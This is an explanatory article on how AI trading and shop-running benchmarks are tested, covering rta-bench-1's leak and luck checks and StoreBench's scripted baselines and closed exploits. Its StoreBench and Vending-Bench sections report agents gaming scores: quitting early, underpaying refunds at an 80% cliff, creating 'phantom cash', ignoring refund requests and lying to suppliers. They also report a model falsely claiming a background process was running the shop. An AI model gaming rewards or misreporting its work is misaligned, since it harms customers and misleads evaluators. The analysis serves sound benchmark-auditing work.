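Wang built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to check the same trading runs for leaks, memory, exposure and luck. It looks for leaks by replacing future prices and headlines with random ones, and it tests stock picking by replacing the agent's stocks with randomly chosen ones.

The benchmark covers three periods of the US stock market: a rise from January to November 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In each period, the agent starts with $100,000 and can choose from 56 large companies in 11 sectors. It can hold up to ten stocks at a time and can't sell short. It makes decisions after the close of every fifth trading day. Its orders fill at the next open and incur trading costs.

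Wang tested six models from four companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. In 43 of the 91 runs, the agent saw real stock names and dates. In the other 48, which were "blind", it saw aliases such as S01, day numbers, and prices rescaled to start at 100.

### A headline rule that trades on evening news

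Wang measured how much a backtest gains when it matches news to prices by calendar date, and so trades at the 16:00 close on headlines published later that evening. The test applies a simple rule to the 2026 data, buying a stock for one day after a headline about the company beating earnings estimates or raising its outlook, and short-selling after one about a miss or a lowered outlook.

The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades when Wang joined news by calendar date and ran trades from one close to the next. Wang then made each headline available only after its publication time and filled orders at the next open. The same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

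The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points in the first version and lost 8.3 in the second. If each headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first version lost about 15.5 basis points on average, so trades on the after-close headlines earned more than that version's total profit.

Evening headlines are valuable in a backtest that fills orders at the earlier 16:00 close, because it buys before prices jump on earnings news. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, cite research showing that more than 95% of US firms report earnings when the exchange is shut. They studied 50 heavily traded stocks from 2008 to 2020 and found that prices jumped in more than 90% of after-hours sessions with an earnings announcement, but in less than 4% of those without one.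 A simple strategy that traded on the announcement at quoted prices earned 0.72% per trade. Waiting five seconds reduced this to 0.41%, and longer delays left no statistically significant profit.

The leak is profitable only if the agent gets both the late news and the early price. In a separate experiment, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next open, when the price already reflected the news. Across 18 pairs of runs, their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than with correctly timed news (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9).

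Trading at an early price also helps little if the program has no later information. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting programs that use only daily prices and trading volumes, changing one backtest rule at a time. When the programs could trade at the same closing price they had just used as data, the Sharpe ratio of four types of program on US stocks rose by an average of only 0.07. When they could instead buy at the day's opening price using data from the whole day, including the hours after the open, it rose by about 12.

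The headline rule finds this leak without a language model, but only because someone already suspected that evening news was the problem.

### Replaying a run with a random future

The look-ahead check can find leaks that the tester hasn't thought of. It relies on the fact that if an agent sees only the past, changing the future can't change what it sees. Wang's check works as follows:

1. The harness saves every reply that the model gives during a run.
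2. The tester chooses a cut day and makes a copy of the market in which random prices and headlines replace the real ones after that day.
3. The harness replays the run on this copy, using the saved replies in place of the model.
4. The tester compares every observation up to the cut day with the original. If even one character differs, the run fails.

The check uses saved replies, so it needs no new model calls. This also prevents false alarms, because each observation includes the agent's portfolio, and a model that answered differently the second time would change later observations even without a leak.

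To find out whether the check works, Wang planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each period, for a total of 48 cases:

- The harness joined headlines to prices by calendar date.
- The observation included each stock's return for the next trading day.
- The harness read headline times four hours too early, as if New York times were in UTC.
- The harness dated one headline in twenty three days too early.

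Wang's software placed the cuts at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period. With these cuts, the check caught 36 of the 48 leaks, missing the first three kinds in all four 2026 runs. When Wang moved each cut to the nearest day the agent made a decision, the check caught all 48. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered harness with either set of cuts.

Suppose an agent decides after Tuesday's close and a leak lets it see Tuesday evening's headlines. If the cut is on Tuesday, the copy has random headlines that evening, so Tuesday's observation changes and the run fails. If the cut is on Wednesday, the copy still has Tuesday evening's real headlines, so the observation doesn't change. The agent's next decision comes after the cut, where the check doesn't compare anything, so the leak goes unnoticed.

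With one decision every five days, a randomly placed cut has a 20% chance of landing on a decision day. There is a 51% chance that three such cuts all miss, and all three missed in 2026. The leak with headlines dated three days early was easier to catch because it could affect a decision up to three days before the cut.

After moving the cuts, Wang ran the check on 109 recorded runs, including all 91 in the main study, and every run passed. This is good evidence that the runs had none of the planted kinds of leak, but it doesn't prove that no leak exists. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, points out that such tests cover only the data and days that the tester tries. In an experiment with 33 planted leaks, a detector that compared two runs missed 18.

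Fonseca's alternative is a program that inspects the backtest's steps without running them and works out when each piece of data becomes available. It missed none of the 33 leaks, but it also rejected some sound backtests. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every possible backtest as free of look-ahead. Certification is possible when data becomes available on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the data's values, as in most real backtests.

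Another approach is to control what the agent can see. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels every record with the time it became available, and its harness withholds the record until then. This only works if the times are right. Wang's check has the same weakness, because if the news feed stores a headline under a time that is too early, the tester will treat it as past news and leave it unchanged.

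Neither method removes hindsight from the choice of stocks, and Wang's list consists of today's largest companies. A portfolio holding equal amounts of the 56 stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Randomizing prices after the cut doesn't change the list, so the look-ahead check can't detect this advantage. A fair test of stock picking therefore has to compare the agent with other choices from the same list.

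### Swapping the agent's stocks for random ones

Wang's first random comparison tests individual decisions. If an agent buys a bank's shares on a Tuesday, the test replaces the bank with another financial company chosen at random from the list and keeps the same date. It does this for every purchase and sale in a run, and repeats it 1,000 times. Each repetition gives an average five-day return relative to SPY, with the sign reversed for sales. The run's percentile rank is the percentage of random versions that it beats.

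An agent that picked stocks at random within each sector would produce another random version, equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its rank would average 50 over many runs. The language models' average rank was 54.

The second comparison tests whole portfolios. It keeps the size of each of the agent's holdings on each day but replaces every stock with a random one from the same sector, 200 times per run. The models' average rank was 48. When the replacements could come from any sector, the average rank was 55, which Wang interprets as a small benefit from choosing sectors.

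These differences from 50 could be due to chance. For an agent without skill, one run's rank has a standard deviation of about 29 points, so the average of 91 independent runs has a standard error of about 3. Even the average of 55 is less than two standard errors above 50. The true uncertainty is larger because many runs used the same model on the same trading days.

Random swaps also help to interpret the comparison with SPY. Five days after the agents sold a stock, it was ahead of SPY by 0.32% on average, and Wang concludes that the agents tended to sell too early. But the 56 stocks as a group also beat SPY over the three periods, by an average of about 0.16% every five days, so about half of the 0.32% lead would have appeared for a typical stock on the list. The stocks that the agents bought beat SPY by 0.18%, about the same as the typical stock.

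An agent that buys the same stock five weeks in a row has made one large bet, but swapping each decision separately spreads the money in its random versions over several stocks. The random versions' results will vary less than the agent's, so a lucky or unlucky agent will rank at the extremes too often. This may be why seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when chance alone would put about 4.5 in each group.

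*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing each stock in a portfolio with a random one and using the same replacement wherever that stock appears. The dates and amounts stay the same, so the random version makes equally concentrated bets. Zhang studied a policy that buys 24 large stocks on the combined advice of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and sells when DeepSeek recommends selling.

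In a separate test of the policy's sales, 58.5% of the stocks sold had fallen about a month later, compared with 51.4% of random stocks on the same dates. Random choices did at least as well as the policy 16% of the time. With only 53 sales, the 7-point gap is about one standard error, so the test could easily miss modest skill at choosing what to sell.

Random portfolios can also control for trading costs. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) compares 100 trading programs trained by reinforcement learning, each holding 15 of 103 stocks, with 200 random portfolios that trade as much as the programs do. The two groups' median returns over the test period differed by less than a percentage point. The programs' stocks beat the average of all 103 by 1.5 basis points a day, but the median program spent 2.8 basis points a day on trading. A program can therefore have a slight ability to pick stocks and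 still lose money by trading on it.

The average return of random portfolios is less informative than a tested portfolio's rank among them. In OpenPM, random portfolios of about 20 stocks returned an average of 0.7% over two months in 2026, while SPY returned 5.8%. A portfolio of the 20 stocks that language-model analysts ranked highest returned 7.2% or 8.0%, depending on the analyst model. The random average doesn't show how many random portfolios also reached 7%. Cai and colleagues tested only one starting date and don't present the returns as proof of skill.

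### Random headlines

Wang also tested whether the agents benefited from reading the news. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with positive headlines. In one set of runs, Wang shuffled the headlines between stocks on each decision day, so the agent received the usual amount of news but about the wrong companies. In another set, the agent received no news.

Compared with the same model's normal runs, shuffling the news changed the return by −2.2 points (95% interval −5.3 to +1.1), and removing it changed the return by −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7). Neither change is statistically significant, and average decision quality didn't fall in either case. However, 18 pairs of runs are too few to rule out that correct headlines added a few points a year to the return.

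The news barely predicted returns from the time the agents could trade. A stock's news score had a rank correlation of 0.004 with its return over the following five days, where zero means no relationship, so an agent could read every headline correctly and still gain nothing from it.

### Separating alpha from exposure

The table shows each model's average return in the blind runs, in per cent, with three baselines.

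| Agent or strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| SPY | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |
| Trend-following script | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |

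Every model beat SPY in 2022, when the market fell, and every model trailed it in 2026, when the market rose. This is most likely because the agents held much of their money in cash. On an average day, they had 44% of their money in stocks in 2022 and 57% in 2026.

To separate such exposure from stock picking, Wang fitted this equation to each run's daily returns:

return − T-bill return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

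T-bills, which are short-term US government debt, stand in for cash. The market factor is SPY's return minus that of T-bills. Size is the return of small companies minus SPY's. Growth is the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index with many technology companies, minus SPY's. Momentum is the return of the top third of the stocks, ranked by recent performance, minus that of the bottom third. Each b coefficient works like beta, but for one factor.

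None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the total absolute size of the return's components. This is different from the share of profit that came from exposure. For example, if exposure contributes +7 points and alpha −2, the return is 5%, and exposure makes up 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, of the components.

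The lack of a significant alpha in any single run is only weak evidence that the agents lack skill. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so it would have to exceed about 14% a year to be significant. An agent's true alpha would have to be about 20% a year to give an 80% chance of detecting its skill in one run, which would be extraordinary for a portfolio of large stocks. The average alpha over all runs is much more precise, and it makes a sizeable positive alpha across these models unlikely.

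A significant alpha wouldn't prove skill either. The policy in Zhang's study, measured as a portfolio, had an alpha of 51% a year against the Nasdaq 100, with a 95% interval from 1% to 100%. It made all its profit on two chip makers, Micron and AMD, and lost money overall on its other stocks. When Zhang scored each recommendation separately and accounted for six standard factors, the alpha was −0.67% per 20 trading days, and its interval included zero.

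One instruction can change an agent's market exposure enough to reorder a leaderboard. In an experiment with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash. This raised its return by 24.3 percentage points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020. The average change across all three periods was 0.1 points, but a benchmark that covered only 2022 would have recorded a large improvement.

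The trend-following script beat every agent in 2026 and 2020, but some of its lead may come from luck. It was the best of five scripts in both years, and another script, which bought stocks at 20-day highs, lost 6.5% in 2026 and 15.1% in 2022. The trend-following script's 2020 return also benefited from a stock list that included many stocks that later did well.

### How much repeated runs differ

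Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs that year returned between 1.5% and 16.1%, so a single run could have put it near the top or the bottom of the ranking.

The seed sets the aliases in blind runs, but the aliases don't seem to cause much of the variation. When Wang repeated runs with the same seed, returns still differed by an average of 5.4 points, although small code changes between some of the runs may have contributed. Randomness in the models' answers is the more likely cause. One different purchase early in the year changes the model's portfolio at every later decision.

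If returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for one run. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two models would then need about 14 runs of each. A 2-point difference would require more than 80. Wang had one to six blind runs per model and period.

Extra runs don't reduce the effect of market luck, because they all trade on the same price history. If growth stocks do well in 2026, a model that tends to pick them will lead in run after run but may not lead in 2027.

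### What the models remembered about 2022

Other research has shown that language models remember market history, and Wang tested whether these agents used those memories. Wang first asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods, without giving it any data. For 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

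For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55. This roughly indicates how well the model predicts without recall, and the 2022 score is far above it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed strong recall of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, while Llama's was 0.06.

GPT-5.6 Luna did not forecast better when it had the stocks' real names along with the same price data. Across all models, the 43 runs with real names returned 1.3 points more than matching blind runs. They also held more stock. Their average beta was 0.21 higher, and beta was higher in 38 of the 43 pairs.

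GPT-5.6 Luna's results for 2022 are the clearest sign that it didn't trade on its memories. It lost an average of 9.7% in the six runs with real names and 3.7% in the six blind runs. With real names, it took on more exposure to a falling market, even though it could recall how the stocks had fallen. An agent that used those memories would have held more cash when it recognised the year.

This result may not apply to other agents. A different prompt could lead a model to use memorized information, and a blind run doesn't hide every clue. Wang therefore recommends reporting a memory test alongside the trading scores.

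### Skills that the random swaps miss

The comparison with random portfolios doesn't measure market timing, because every random portfolio has the same amount invested as the agent's on each day. If an agent sells everything the day before a crash and buys back at the bottom, every random portfolio does too. The agent would have an average rank of about 50 despite perfect timing.

The agents timed the market poorly in 2020. Stocks made up 69% of their accounts at the market's peak on 19 February, but only 14% at its low on 23 March. Prices had regained most of their losses by the end of June, but the agents still had just 42% in stocks. The random versions made the same mistake, so it didn't lower the agents' ranks.

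Bad timing can still affect alpha, because the regression gives each run one fixed market exposure for the whole period. An agent that holds more stock before a fall than before a recovery does worse than that average exposure predicts, which lowers its alpha. Wang suggests that the agents' stock choices may explain their negative average alpha. But those choices were about average in the portfolio test, so poor timing and trading costs are at least as plausible.

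Unlike the swaps, a random test of timing would keep the agent's stocks and randomly shift the dates when it moved money in and out of cash. LiveTradeBench's delay test comes closer, but it shifts the stocks and the cash together.

The choice of models and market also limits the results. Wang tested small and mid-size models that answered once per decision, without tools or long-term memory. Larger models with time to research each company might choose better. Of the 91 runs, 18 used Llama, which made 1 to 20 decisions per run, too few to say much about its skill.

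Large US stocks are also among the hardest to beat, because many traders follow them and their prices adjust quickly to news. In the first hour after headlines about earnings or company forecasts, ten of the most newsworthy stocks moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of the news. An agent that decides once a week and trades the next morning misses most of these moves. It might earn more from smaller companies, whose prices react more slowly.

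## StoreBench: scripted policies and a policy that plays known exploits

Random stock swaps work in rta-bench-1 because one share can replace another. A shop's profit depends on many linked decisions about prices, inventory and deliveries, so there is no equally simple swap. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) instead measures how well six scripted policies run a simulated clothing shop, and uses the results as a scale for language models. One of the six plays every exploit the researchers found and closed, to check that none still works.

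### The shop and its clock

The agent runs Ostrelle, a fictional online shop, for 30 to 45 simulated days in eleven tasks and for a full year in a twelfth. The shop uses Medusa, a real open-source program for online stores, and starts with 18 months of past orders. Forty suppliers differ in price, delivery time and defect rate. The agent can't see what drives demand and has to infer it from its own sales.

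The agent has 29 tools for jobs such as shipping an order, changing a price or refunding a return. Nearly every call uses one operation. In the short tasks, the agent gets 11 to 20 operations for each 12-hour window, and unused ones don't carry over. Reading a sales report leaves one fewer operation for shipping orders. The clock moves only when the agent uses up its operations or ends the window, so a slow model has as much simulated time as a fast one.

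The tasks differ in their budgets and events. In one, the shop's biggest supplier fails, and in another, demand collapses without announcement. Each task comes in three versions with different random seeds, which makes 33 versions of the short tasks. Repeating the same actions in the same version produces exactly the same accounts.

### The score

The score has three parts:

score = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

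Reliability is the average of two rates, for orders shipped on time and returns handled. Continuity is the share of the task's windows that the agent attended. The business part depends on how much the shop's net assets grew, with unsold stock counted only at its clearance value:

business = (growth − z) / s, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 cut to 1

Here z is the growth of a shop whose manager attends every window but never acts, and s is the gap between z and the best script's growth. Suppose the inactive manager's shop loses $10,000 and the best script gains $30,000. Then z is −$10,000 and s is $40,000, so an agent that gains $10,000 has a business score of 0.5. If it also has a reliability of 0.8 and attends every window, its total is 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.1, or 0.61. The business score is more informative than a dollar balance alone, like Vending-Bench 2's, because it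 measures the profit against two known results.

The published scores don't quite fit this formula. The best script should have a business score of 1, and so a total of at least 0.8 if it attends every window, but no script scores above 0.78 in any version of any task. The researchers most likely used a scale that extends higher than the one they describe, which would put the best script's business score below 1.

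### Six scripted policies

Raghuvanshi and colleagues call their scripts anchor policies because each script's measured score fixes a point on the scale. The scripts use the same tools and operation budgets as the language models. The table shows the scripts' average scores on the eleven short tasks.

| Anchor policy | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | Takes no part in the task | 0.000 |
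| Exploiter | Plays every exploit that the researchers have closed | 0.039 |
| Absentee | Attends every window but never acts | 0.100 |
| Blast-list | Ships every order and decides nothing else | 0.463 |
| Rule-based | Works through a fixed checklist | 0.638 |
| Smart-triage | Uses rules of thumb to run the shop | 0.764 |

None of the six policies acts at random. Blast-list comes closest to the random traders in Gode and Sunder's markets, because it shows what a policy can score without judgement. It earns 61% of smart-triage's score just by shipping existing orders. A model that scores 0.46 has therefore shown no more skill than a script that never sets a price or buys stock.

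*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale for a simulated Indian general store. Its scripted shopkeeper earned an average of 103,434 rupees in 30 days, while a shop with no manager lost 114,995. The best of four language models earned 13,683. Two models lost more than the unmanaged shop, one of them because it kept ordering goods it couldn't sell. StoreBench can't show a result like this, because its business score is 0 for every shop that grows no more than the absentee's.

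A script can also beat a model because it has access to more information. The scripted shopkeeper in KiranaBench reads its stock levels directly, while the models have to rely on staff reports. Churiwal and colleagues therefore describe the script as a yardstick, not a competitor. StoreBench's scripts have no such access, but whoever wrote them presumably knew how the simulation worked.

### Four conditions for every task

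A language model passes a task if its score reaches a threshold, which is normally the midpoint between the two best honest trading scripts. In one version of the task "steady", rule-based scores 0.67 and smart-triage 0.77, so the threshold is 0.72. Before using a task, Raghuvanshi and colleagues check four conditions, which they call gates:

- Rule-based and smart-triage must both outscore blast-list and the inactive scripts.
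- The better of the two must beat blast-list by a minimum margin.
- The threshold must be far enough from the scores on either side of it that random variation won't decide who passes. If the two best scripts tie, it goes just below their score.
- The exploiter must score below every honest script.

One candidate task, "skeleton-crew", failed the second condition. Under its original operation budget, shipping orders in bulk earned more than smart-triage's more selective approach. This can happen without a bug. If every shipped order earns $20 and an agent has ten operations, using three of them on reports costs $60, which may be more than the reports are worth. Raghuvanshi and colleagues rebalanced the task and measured the scripts again instead of relaxing the condition. A random agent would not have revealed the problem, because you have to compare a careful script with a careless one to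 see that the task rewards volume.

The researchers keep a task only if judgement, as implemented in their own scripts, beats bulk shipping, so smart-triage's lead over blast-list is partly due to selection. Smart-triage's pass rate, 32 of the 33 versions, is even less informative because the threshold is normally set just below the best script's score. It fails only one version of "perfect-storm", where the checklist did better.

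### Exploits that the researchers closed

Raghuvanshi and colleagues found flaws by auditing 756 early trials and searching the code for exploits. Their catalogue has nine entries, each with a regression test that automatically repeats the old fault after every code change and reports whether it has returned.

One flaw rewarded agents for quitting. The early version calculated continuity from the windows an agent had played instead of all the windows in the task. An agent that quit after 5 of 60 windows earned the full 0.1 points for continuity, when it should have earned about 0.008. In the audit, 97% of trials had perfect continuity, including 16 in which the agent had quit. The researchers fixed this by dividing by the total number of windows. A random agent that never quits would not trigger the flaw. One that can quit would trigger it often, but its total score would still be low, so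 a tester would have to check continuity separately to notice the flaw.

Agents could also escape their obligations when an episode ended, because the environment cancelled all open orders without charging fines and left them out of the on-time rate. In 478 of the early trials, or 63%, the agent avoided at least five obligations this way. Many of these agents may just have had orders left over, so the figure doesn't show how many tried to cheat. The environment now settles every obligation that fell due before the end. A random agent leaves many orders unshipped, so it would have escaped fines too, but its score still wouldn't have looked good. Comparing the number of late orders with the fines charged would have exposed the error.

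The "refund cliff" made it profitable to underpay customers. A refund of at least 80% of the price closed the return with full credit for reliability, so the best choice was to refund exactly 80%. On a $50 dress, the shop kept $10 without lowering its score. The catalogue doesn't report how often agents did this. A random agent that picked refunds evenly between nothing and the full price would reach the 80% threshold one time in five. Its average score would look normal, but a plot of credit against refund size would show a jump at 80%.

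Credit now rises with the share refunded, which weakens the incentive to underpay but may not remove it. Refunding only 80% of every return lowers the total score by 0.02 points. With the $40,000 scale from the earlier example, keeping about $1,140 in cash adds the same amount to the business part. Underpaying would still raise the score if customers returned goods worth more than about $5,700. In the scored runs, language models often refunded too little and ended up worse off, because the customer refused the refund and the shop later paid a fine.

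"Phantom cash" came from an accounting error. The platform pays the shop for a sale only after a delay. In the early version, refunding the customer before that payment gave the shop spendable cash that no sale had produced. The refund now reduces the amount the platform still owes. The catalogue doesn't report how often the error occurred. A random agent with access to the refund tool could trigger it, but the agent's losses from bad prices and late deliveries might hide the gain. Making one refund and checking the books is a more sensitive test because, like a pair of mirror-image trades, it avoids the noise of full runs. If a customer gets $50 back, the shop's cash plus the money the platform owes it should fall by $50.

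The last two entries in the catalogue are bugs that hurt honest agents. The environment didn't add up refunds paid in instalments, so 4,965 returns in 496 trials stayed open even though the customers had received enough money. A rounding error also blocked some full refunds while letting smaller ones through. A search for suspiciously high scores would miss both. An honest script that refunds in full and then checks whether the return has closed would find the rounding error immediately.

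### What the exploiter can miss

Raghuvanshi and colleagues rerun the exploiter whenever they calibrate the benchmark. Its score of 0.039 means a policy can no longer do well by playing the known exploits alone, but a language model could use an exploit while running the shop competently. An exploit that added 0.05 points to smart-triage's score could pass the fourth condition, because the exploiter would still score less than the absentee's 0.100. Adding each exploit to smart-triage, one at a time, would measure this gain directly.

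Playing all the exploits in one run may also make some of them look weaker. Continuity contributes up to 0.1 points, so with a total of 0.039, the exploiter attended at most 39% of the windows on average. It probably leaves early because quitting is one of the exploits, which would give it less time to profit from the others.

The fourth condition is also less strict than it sounds. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that every task passes, even though the exploiter scores 0.039 and the do-nothing policy scores 0.000, so they evidently don't count do-nothing as an honest script here.

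The more basic limit is that the exploiter can play only the exploits in the catalogue. Closing these can steer a trained model towards others. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, which used simulations of social rules and regulations. They trained a model to maximise its score under each set of rules and added a new rule whenever it found a loophole. The model kept finding new, subtler loopholes.

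### Random search and hill climbing

Raghuvanshi and colleagues also ran two automatic searches for unknown exploits on one version of "steady". Random search tries many unrelated candidates and keeps the best. Hill climbing makes small changes to the best candidate so far and keeps those that raise its score. After 300 episodes each, the best score was 0.21 for random search and 0.40 for hill climbing, both well below the threshold of 0.72.

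Random search uses the best result instead of the average used for a random agent, and it can try policies that respond to what they observe. Older work on reinforcement learning shows why this baseline is worth running. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller and Glasmachers (2020) gave small neural networks random weights and tested them on standard control tasks without any training. Some did so well that the researchers called a few popular benchmarks trivial. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) searched at random for simple policies that make simulated robots walk, and matched the efficiency of the best learning methods of the time.

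StoreBench's low search scores show that it isn't trivial in this sense, but they are weak evidence against hidden exploits. Blast-list, a script that ships every order, scores 0.49 on the same version of "steady", higher than either search. A search that misses such an obvious strategy could easily miss a subtle flaw. Even if each of the 300 random episodes had a 1% chance of finding an exploit, there would be a 5% chance that all of them missed it, and they would be far more likely to miss an exploit that requires a rare action sequence.

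A larger search can find exploits that a small one misses. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks by making random changes and combining the best ones. Each round tested 798 networks, more than the total number of episodes in both StoreBench searches. On the Atari game Qbert, the best of three runs averaged 8,000 points after the shorter training time. After five times as much training, one run averaged more than 263,000 points by exploiting a bug in the game, while the other two stayed below 17,000. A tester who stopped early or ran the search only once would probably have missed the bug. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples of similar searches that exploited simulator bugs, often ones the designers didn't know about.

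The number of loopholes a search finds depends on its method as well as its size. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that prompt or sample a model without training it, giving each the same number of attempts. They tested the methods on rules with real loopholes that regulators later closed. Reinforcement learning found 61% of those loopholes, and the other methods found 43% to 54%. The policies were written plans scored by another language model, so the percentages may not carry over to a shop. Still, they suggest that a search without training underestimates how many loopholes a trained model will find.

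Training can also fail to reveal a flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) studies language models trained on the verdicts of an automatic judge. As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer without the required box, even if the answer was wrong. In one run, the model began to exploit this after about 300 accepted samples. Another run produced only 5 such answers among 76,800 and never learned the exploit, though the flaw was there throughout.

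Raghuvanshi and colleagues also trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on StoreBench itself, which was a stronger search than their 300 episodes. The training used 1,080 episodes on five separate tasks of 7 to 15 days. The model's average score on the eleven short test tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of episodes that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. They attribute most of the gain to ordinary work, since the trained model shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. But it still scored below blast-list, so this run is weak evidence of what a much stronger model might find after longer training.

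### Language models and human experts

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested seven language models three times on each version of each task. The table compares them with smart-triage and with human experts who used the same tools and budgets.

| Player | Short tasks | Passed | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage | 0.764 | 97% | 0.764 |
| Human experts | 0.708 | 39% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 49% | 0.976 |
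| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 36% | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 29% | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 20% | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 15% | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 19% | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 8% | 0.862 |

On the short tasks, no model matched smart-triage on average, and only two beat the rule-based checklist. Muse Spark did worse than blast-list. In 26% of trials, the models bought too little stock or bought it too late.

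The human experts' lead over DeepSeek, 0.008, is too small to mean much. Their scores varied widely between tasks, so their average has a standard error of about 0.03. The lead also depends on how the score is weighted. The humans were more reliable, but DeepSeek had the higher business score, 0.614 against 0.599, and would come first if only growth counted.

The selection of results also helped the humans. The researchers kept one result for each of the 33 versions and replaced three earlier attempts. Two of the replacements were coached retries by the same person, and the third replaced a run affected by a platform fault. If the first completed attempts had counted, the human average would have been 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8. The humans' briefing also included starting advice similar to smart-triage's rules, while the models received no information about scoring or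 hidden events.

### Scores near the maximum over a full year

In the full-year results, by contrast, four models scored about 0.97, compared with 0.764 for smart-triage. To score 0.97, an agent needs a business score of at least 0.96. If smart-triage attended every window and had a reliability of 0.8 or more, its business score was at most 0.72. In that case, the four models' growth, measured from the absentee's result, was at least a third higher than smart-triage's.

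This could reflect skill, since a model that chooses stock well can reinvest its profits for a year, while a fixed script keeps applying the same rules. The full-year task also has no scripted shocks, and the checklist did as well as smart-triage in two of its three versions, so running the shop adequately may not be hard. Raghuvanshi and colleagues point out that their scripts don't represent the best possible play.

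The models also had better conditions in the full-year task. They ran in Claude Code, a harness that summarises old context to make room for new information, and had a large allowance for reasoning before each action. The harness for the short tasks did not summarise anything. Because the harness and task length changed together, the researchers can't tell how much each contributed. Running the short tasks in Claude Code would help separate their effects.

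An undiscovered exploit is another possible explanation. The researchers don't break the four models' profits down by source, and their search baselines covered only a 30-day task. The cap on the business score also makes an exploit harder to spot, because an agent that grew its shop ten times as much as the best script would score the same as one that reached the cap honestly. The cap is useful in training because it limits the reward for a very profitable exploit, but testers looking for exploits should examine the uncapped growth.

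Because StoreBench can replay runs exactly, the researchers could test this explanation by changing a suspicious rule, such as the timing of refunds, and replaying a model's recorded actions in the altered shop. If most of the extra profit disappeared, it probably depended on that rule. This would work best for rules that affect only the accounts, since a change in demand would make many of the recorded actions pointless.

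Gemini 3.8 Flash had a low full-year score because, in four of nine attempts, it claimed that a background process was running the shop and then waited. These attempts averaged about 0.1, the same as the absentee script. The other five averaged 0.799.

### An engine that outsiders can't test

Raghuvanshi and colleagues have released the scoring code, five training tasks and ten sample runs, but not the simulation engine or the test tasks. Other researchers can recalculate a score from a run's accounts, but they can't use the simulated shop to run their own random agent, exploiter or search, so they can't check the exploiter's 0.039 or investigate the full-year scores. Churiwal and colleagues did release KiranaBench's environment and scripts.

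Secrecy keeps developers from training models on the test tasks and makes it harder for a model to recall the rules, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with Vending-Bench. But it leaves the search for flaws to StoreBench's publisher, which has a commercial interest in the result. The publisher sells reinforcement-learning tasks and custom evaluations, according to AfterQuery's *LLM training datasets and open benchmarks*. It could keep the test tasks private and still let outside testers submit scripts to the engine, with a limit on the number of runs to prevent training.

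## Vending-Bench and CoffeeBench: profit from deception and circular trades

In Vending-Bench, an agent that ignores a customer's refund request keeps the money. People disagree about whether profit made this way, or by lying to suppliers, reflects business skill or a flaw in the simulation. StoreBench treated underpaid refunds as an exploit and changed its rules.

### Three versions of the vending machine

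The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could keep a simple business going over a long period. It had the same starting money, daily fee and email ordering as Vending-Bench 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies using real information about each wholesaler, and set each product's reference price, base sales and price sensitivity. A formula then calculated daily sales from these values, the price charged, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products.

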